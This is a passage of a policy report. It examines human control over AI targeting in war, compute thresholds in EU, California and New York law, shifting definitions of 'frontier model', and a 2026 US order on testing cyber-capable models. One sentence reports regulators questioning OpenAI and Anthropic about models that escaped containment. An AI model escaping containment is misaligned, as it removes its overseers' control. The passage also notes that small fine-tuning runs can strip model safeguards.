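The students in the simulator were not trained soldiers, and their mistakes had trivial consequences. But many soldiers who approve targets have less time than the students did, and often have no instrument that is always right. A larger experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This gives some support to the training requirements in the Geneva text.

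Reports from Gaza describe human control that was only nominal. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The sources said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

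The Israeli military denied this account. It said Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The testimony is anonymous, and no outside body has been able to check it against the military's records. If the testimony is accurate, an officer working at that speed could approve 180 targets in an hour, including about 18 people the system had wrongly marked.

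Lavender is a target-recommendation tool, so it would fall outside most of the definitions in Geneva. The July 2024 draft, which mentions "nominal human input", might have covered it if delegations had treated Lavender and the weapons it directed as one system. Of the three phrases for human control, only "meaningful human control" plainly rules out counting a 20-second check of a target's sex. The American phrase would rule it out if 20 seconds of judgment is not an "appropriate" level, which the army concerned would decide.

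A signed approval form does not establish human control either. A commentary for the Lieber Institute notes that human approval records authorisation but does not by itself show that the commander understood the recommendation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that standards of civilian protection could gradually decline as armies come to treat a system's probability score as a legal assessment.

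The same question arises over nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding, and for the United States it repeated existing policy, but it turned a unilateral promise into a mutual one. The statement clearly rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself.

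But it covers only the *decision*. It would not affect software that detects a launch, estimates how many missiles are coming and ranks the possible responses. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and warning and briefing use up much of that time. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's assessment is in a position uncomfortably like the Patriot crew's.

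### The case for flexible wording

Governments that prefer the terms "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" have good reasons. A warship's air defences may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, but requiring approval makes much more sense for a drone hunting individuals in a city. A fixed standard would be either too strict for the warship or too lenient for the drone.

More human control does not always mean less harm. British bomber crews in 1941 chose when to release every bomb, yet an official study of photographs from their raids found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking a target had come within five miles of it. Guided weapons can be far more accurate while leaving less for their crews to do. The American delegation has long argued that weapons should carry out a commander's intentions, and that automation can help.

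Open terms are also normal in international humanitarian law (IHL), which requires "feasible" precautions and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is "excessive". Armies, lawyers and courts work out what these words mean in particular cases, and "context-appropriate" could acquire a meaning in the same way. But IHL attaches such words to firm duties that courts can enforce, while the drafts from December 2025 onwards attached "context-appropriate" to a list of measures that states "should" take.

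Consensus may also require flexible wording, but the measures in the December 2025 draft were already flexible enough for the warship's Phalanx gun. The gun fires at missiles and aircraft within a few kilometres, sailors can switch it on for a limited period and off again, and it does not rewrite its own targets. It could meet every measure without anyone approving each shot, while a drone that searches a city for people all night could not meet them all.

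## Compute thresholds in law

A rule on autonomous weapons can describe what the weapon does, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed function. Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need another way to identify them, preferably before anyone uses them. The European Union, California and New York identify them mainly by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model.

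### Why lawmakers count computation

A language model learns by processing text in short pieces called tokens and adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. For a common type of model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for the computation this takes:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More parameters and more training data both tend to make a model more capable, and training compute roughly tracks both in a single number. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability.

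A compute threshold is also practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, notes that compute can be measured with established methods, that developers can estimate it before a model exists, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. Tests of a model's abilities come after the developer has spent most of the money.

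Training is expensive, so a high threshold affects few companies. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $5.6 million. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In its example for Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation, which roughly doubles both costs. None of these figures includes salaries, data or failed experiments.

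*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule tied to compute would not affect anyone else. This argument is more convincing for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP than for one of 10²⁵, because many well-funded start-ups can now afford a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

### The European Union's two routes

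The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. The first applies to all of them and requires documentation and a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Under the indicative criterion in the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (about $56,000 on the assumptions above) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is out of scope even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

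The AI Act imposes heavier duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", including evaluations, incident reports and protection against theft. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

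A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so notice is often due before training begins. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. According to the guidelines, a provider can't use its safeguards to avoid the classification, since a model with good safeguards still has the underlying capabilities.

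The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the seven criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, number of users and the tools it can use. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, though this is only one factor in the decision.

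Designation depends on someone noticing the model. A scientific panel can alert the Commission, but its members took office only in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by November 2026 they had helped draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, but it mentions no designation.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Amendments that took effect a few days earlier did not change the 10²⁵ threshold. Their changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create intimate images of people without their consent, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

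### Modified models

Companies often build on a model that someone else has released. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this high cutoff keeps most firms that adapt models for their own purposes from becoming providers.

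The one-third rule can leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The modified model has used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is over the threshold. But the addition is 22 percent of the original compute, so the second company normally isn't a provider, and the first company's model was below the threshold.

The allowance also grows with the original model. If a model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could use almost 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it without taking on any duties, although half that amount triggers the presumption for a new model. The Commission could still intervene, because the fraction is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

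Compute is a particularly poor guide to the risk from removing a model's safeguards. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of further training can do this, and it may raise the risk far more than using much more compute to improve the model's Portuguese.

### California and New York

The American figure of 10²⁶ FLOP comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above that size to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly committee's summary, the bill would have required risk assessments for especially advanced systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought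 a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a "frontier model" under SB 53 must be designed for generality of output, be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, and have been trained on a broad data set with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law has no equivalent of the EU's designation.

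The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer". PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* defines this as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a finding in the act in which the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

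New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's signature to December 2025 and the amendment to 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

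The amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the compute spending requirement for developers with a $500 million revenue requirement (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that this narrowed the group of large frontier developers.

### Which computation counts

Two laws with the same threshold can cover different models if they count different phases of development. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used in training. Under *Recital 111*, available from the AI Act Service Desk, this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the Commission's guidelines give more detail. The American column below follows SB 53, whose definition New York adopted.

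| Computation | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
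| Tests and research experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Not counted | Not counted |

Reinforcement learning matters more than it used to. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and further training favours whatever worked. California's law names this stage. The Commission's guidelines cover it through a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but they exclude the compute used to train a separate reward model to score the attempts.

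Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples it discards. For example, if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because the Commission says such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. That is a sensible reason to excuse a developer who found the data online, but a weaker one if the developer generated the data itself and knows how much compute it used.

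The largest exclusion is for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent". Suppose the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the student took 5 × 10²⁴, including the compute used to generate private data for it with the parent. The student counts as a 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP model and is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even if it inherits much of the parent's ability. The guidelines give no reason. One may be that a company often can't know how much compute another company's parent model took, but the exclusion also applies when one company trained both.

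The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have closed part of this gap. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute used to train the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended law follows California's definition, which doesn't mention distillation.

The Commission also allows for error in estimates of the total, accepting any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. This allowance is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but less necessary afterwards, when the developer has records of its chip use.

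### Compute spent when the model runs

After release, a model uses compute each time it answers a question, a process engineers call inference. Longer reasoning uses more compute and often improves the answers, which weakens the link between training compute and capability. Suppose that using 100 times more compute on each answer improved results as much as ten times more training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶, although no law would count the difference.

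*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes and finds that all set their thresholds by training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Inference is harder to regulate this way because a developer can forecast the compute for a training run, but total inference compute depends on how many people use the model and how long each lets it work. A threshold on compute per answer would not depend on the number of users, but a customer running a downloaded model could exceed it without the developer's knowledge.

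*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, describes four ways a model with frontier capabilities might stay under a training threshold: inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. The Commission's guidelines at least partly address the last two by counting the compute behind any existing weights that a developer merges into a new model or uses as its starting point, but they don't address inference.

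### Cost and revenue tests

Adding a cost test to a compute threshold can only narrow a law's scope. On the assumptions above, New York's original $100 million test corresponds to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the rental price of chips halved, the same money would buy 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law would stop covering models between the two figures even though their training had not changed. The amendment fixed this problem in the definition of a model.

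The revenue test instead limits which developers must comply. It is meant to spare small companies the cost of rules written for large ones, and counting affiliates stops a large company from using a small subsidiary to avoid those rules. But revenue is a weak guide to what a developer can build. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $56 million and $112 million in chip time on the assumptions above, and some AI start-ups have raised billions of dollars before selling anything.

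Such a start-up would still have the duties of a frontier developer, but not the additional duties of a large one. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue rose from $400 million to $5 billion would not become a large frontier developer until the following year. It could release several models during that delay.

### A fixed number while efficiency rises

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. There is no reliable estimate of the current rate for frontier models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, close to the pace researchers measured for language models between 2012 and 2023, a tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). A capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would then need 10²⁵ after 2.1 years and 10²⁴ after 4.2. A tenfold fall would take 3.3 years if the compute needed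 halved each year and one year if it fell tenfold.

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If training efficiency has tripled annually for the three years since, a developer today could match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP then with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/27 as much. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $200,000 of chip time. This estimate assumes that the historical trend has continued and applies to every ability that matters, and neither is certain.

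Developers have also spent far more on training, which pushes more models above a fixed threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, compared with one when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It examined the leading developers' releases and searched benchmark rankings for other models that scored as well as those known to be above the threshold. Few leading developers publish their training compute, so many of Epoch's figures are estimates. Benchmark scores also become a less reliable guide to training compute as efficiency improves.

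Forecasts point to a steep rise:

- *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects total training compute and how developers will divide it among models. It estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶.
- Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030.

These forecasts rest on spending trends from before the autumn 2026 fall in AI shares, but even their low ends imply many more regulated models than lawmakers had in mind. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also tested a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, or a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

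### Capable models below the line

Some strong models fall below even the EU's lower figure. The table applies the Commission's two estimation methods to developers' published numbers. The first two models use only part of their network for each token, so P is the number of parameters active at one time. The estimate for the third uses the H100's peak speed and 50 percent utilisation.

| Model | Developer's published figures | Estimated training compute |
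|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 2.1 million H100 chip-hours | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot made the first two models, and OpenAI made the third. All three were among the strongest models with freely downloadable weights when released. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3 with relatively little further training, and in January 2025 R1 matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many mathematics and programming tests.

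The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 cover only pre-training, but the later stages would have had to use twice as much compute as pre-training for either model to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 times as much to reach California's threshold. These cases show that a developer could come close to the leading models of the day without triggering any of the three laws' thresholds, though they don't show that DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 was dangerous.

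### Raising the threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Most of the pressure so far has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Independent experts who had helped to draft the EU's code of practice also favoured an increase, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

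In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April it had still not committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

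Whether raising the threshold would narrow the rule depends on the rule's purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which suggests that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, now well behind them, should no longer be covered. But if the purpose is to control dangerous abilities, the model should stay covered, because it is as dangerous as it was when the Act passed. More developers can also now build one like it, so efficiency gains would be a reason to lower the threshold.

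*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a suggestion by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to use "effective compute", which adjusts compute for gains from more efficient methods. If a new method halves the compute a task needs, each operation counts double. This would keep a threshold tied to what a model can do, but regulators would need a reliable measure of each developer's methods, many of which are trade secrets. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews by regulators and expert groups instead.

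### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as an initial filter. They argued that compute can identify, with little effort, the models that deserve a closer look, but that evaluations of the model itself should determine what its developer has to do. The same year Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, argued that fixed thresholds are likely to miss real dangers because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Her laboratory also objected that there was no agreed way to count FLOP for different kinds of system, and that better data and new designs improve models without more compute.

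The Commission's guidelines have since addressed much of the complaint about measurement, at least for the EU, by specifying which phases count and treating every operation alike whatever its numerical precision. They don't resolve Hooker's main objection, which recent defenders of thresholds mostly concede. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that many criticisms are reasonable, but value a number that makes it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. The California Report concluded that compute should not be used alone, and that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a first screen for developers who may need closer scrutiny.

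A compute threshold used as a first filter can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. EU law has a way to correct both mistakes, since developers can rebut the classification of a harmless model and the Commission can choose to designate a dangerous one that the threshold missed. The first-filter argument therefore supports the European design fairly well. It gives less support to California's and New York's laws, which exclude any model below 10²⁶ FLOP regardless of how it performs on tests of its abilities.

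*The Closing Window* (2026) names two conditions for an effective training threshold. Advanced models must require large clusters of chips that authorities can monitor, and models trainable below the threshold must not be dangerous. The first condition could fail if developers learn to spread one training run over many small clusters. This is a greater problem for treaty proposals that would forbid large runs outright than for laws under which known companies report their own figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four such proposals, with caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

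The second condition applies to every threshold, and rising efficiency makes it harder to meet each year. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

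## What counts as a frontier model

A compute threshold identifies powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Most voluntary safety commitments instead use a *relative definition*, which counts a model as "frontier" if it matches or beats the best current models. A relative definition has no numerical threshold to update, but someone has to compare the models, usually the developer.

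### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety promises at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to publish a report on each significant new model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found it notable that the agreement explicitly targeted frontier models.

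The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before the public gets them, but its scope clause is much narrower. Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning more powerful than any released model, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

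CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that the commitments left out any new model that was only as capable as GPT-4, as well as specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth. The word "overall" would also exclude a model that outdid every rival at hacking but lagged at everything else.

In September 2023 eight more companies joined, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, and the wording changed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers a new model only if it is more powerful overall than the best one its developer has "produced" so far. Few of these companies had a model close to GPT-4, so the July wording would have covered almost nothing they made. But "produced" can include models a company has never released. A company with one very strong model in its laboratory could therefore sell slightly weaker ones, and the commitments would not require it to test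 any of them.

### From "exceed" to "match or exceed"

Five days after the July promises, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* gives the founding definition, which requires that a model "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, no existing model qualifies, because the most advanced one cannot exceed itself. A future model could qualify, but only until it exists. Yet the Forum offered membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" such models.

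The Frontier Model Forum now uses a wider definition for membership. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum describes this definition as deliberately broader than the current state of the art.

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, written for its AI safety summit in November 2023, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, use nearly the same words. The commitments apply only to frontier models. The companies promised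 to assess severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Four more companies have since joined the commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published the promised kind of safety policy by December 2025. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model to write a policy about. The definition allows this argument, though it is weak because each signatory promised to publish a framework by the next summit.

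### Five models under four wordings

Suppose developers A to E each release one model, in that order, within a year. On an agreed test of overall ability, the models score 90, 100, 98, 101 and 101, and the best older model scores 85. The table shows which releases are covered.

| Model | Score | "Exceeds" the best released model | "Matches or exceeds" the best released model | Either wording, if B's developer also has an unreleased model scoring 105 | Outperforms all models deployed for 12 months |
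|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 100 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 98 | No | No | No | Yes |
| D | 101 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | 101 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The definition covers three models with the wording "exceeds" and four with "matches or exceeds". The additional model is E, which is equally capable as D but was released later. E's developer has no obligations under "exceeds", so a company that expects to tie with a rival benefits from letting the rival release first.

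Exact ties are rare, but test scores are uncertain. If differences of two points or less count as ties, D no longer clearly exceeds B, so "exceeds" covers only A and B. C now matches B, so "matches or exceeds" covers all five. The two wordings therefore differ most when the leading models have similar scores, as they often do.

Counting unreleased models has the largest effect. If B's developer already has a model scoring 105 when it releases B, then B, C, D and E are out of scope and only A is covered. The other developers could not apply the test correctly, because they don't know what unreleased models B's developer has. The July 2023 commitments avoid most of this problem by comparing new models with released ones. The Seoul text refers only to "the most advanced models" and doesn't specify whether they must be on the market.

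### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so OpenAI would not publish a separate card for it.

OpenAI was probably right that its July 2023 promise to publish reports did not cover GPT-4.1. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. GPT-4.1 solved about 55 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available, had solved about 64 percent.

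OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, later explained more fully that GPT-4.1 introduced no new kinds of input or output and did not surpass OpenAI's o3 in intelligence. But OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so o3 was still unreleased when OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 needed no system card. Gemini's score suggests that a comparison with released models would have led to the same decision. Still, a company ahead of every rival could exempt almost anything it sold by comparing it with its own unreleased models.

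Critics objected that the improvement was a reason to publish a safety report. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model, by 21.4 points on the same software test. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that safety reports matter more for more capable models because those models can pose greater risks.

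OpenAI's practice also weakens its explanation that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. Two months earlier, the first version of the system card for GPT-4.5 had said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model either. OpenAI soon removed that sentence, but it had published the card anyway. GPT-4.1 scored almost 27 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the software test but got no card. GPT-4.1 would also probably count as a frontier model under the current definition of the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, since it outperformed the models that had been in wide use for a year. However, the Forum uses that definition to decide who may join, and the definition creates no duty to report.

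In May 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and a smaller version for all users. At the same time, it launched a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The page reports how often models produce harmful content or invent facts, and how often attempts to bypass their safeguards succeed. This was an improvement on publishing nothing, though the page has less detail than a system card.

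Later small models have generally still received system cards. OpenAI's card for o3 also covered the smaller o4-mini, and its August 2025 card for GPT-5 covered the mini and nano versions. OpenAI had revised its policy on severe risks the day after GPT-4.1 came out. The revised policy applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. This test is better than the "frontier" label because it depends on what a model might do rather than on its rank.

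OpenAI still uses the label freely when it reflects well on its models. In March 2026, its *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5.4 as bringing the company's recent advances together "into a single frontier model".

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order on early government access to such models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what level of these capabilities makes a model a "covered frontier model".

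Despite the word "frontier", this test is absolute, so a model that reaches the threshold is covered even if a dozen rivals are better. The order is also the only one of these texts under which the government, not the developer, decides which models qualify. But participation is voluntary. The order provides for a framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Nothing in the order may be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

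The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and has kept it secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that officials will share the coverage threshold only "as appropriate". Outsiders know the framework's scope mainly from people briefed at a meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk.

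If these accounts are accurate, the framework has a cumulative definition, and two of its conditions narrow the order's test:

- *State of the art* brings the comparison with other models back in, so a model can drop out of scope as newer ones overtake it.
- *Closed-source* excludes every model whose weights the public can download, however capable it is.

The order itself mentions neither condition. Nobody outside the process knows how they fit with the NSA's classified threshold.

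Open models are excluded for political and practical reasons. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models improve competition and help defenders find weaknesses. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over those companies. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

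These reasons support leaving an open model alone once it is public, because nobody can recall the copies. They give much less support to exempting American open models from testing before release, the last moment a test could change anything. Officials may have noticed the problem, since Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

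It is also uncertain who applies the definition. The order leaves the decision on the threshold to the NSA's director, but Axios' sources said that various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the reviews. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, names the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce as joint leaders.

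Even the companies involved have only a partial record of the framework's text. Axios reported on 9 September that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document at the August meeting (*Scoop*, 2026). Smaller laboratories that were not invited know even less, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes their complaint that the secrecy could give others a head start. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the president in a coalition letter to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things nobody outside could say. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details.

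Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would show developers how to score just below the threshold and might help attackers. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government did its testing. She argues that an AI developer should likewise be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model.

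The secrecy matters more because the scheme has been less voluntary than its text suggests. On 12 June, ten days after the order and before any framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a general launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. Vague definitions usually help the companies that apply them to themselves, but this one helps the government, which can treat almost any strong closed model as covered and need not explain why it left another out.

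### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a statute. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. According to De Mooy, it identifies these systems by a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would be as clear as California's law but have the same gaps. De Mooy would add tests for dangerous capabilities and a power to update the criteria. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that AI governance belongs where people can see and question it.

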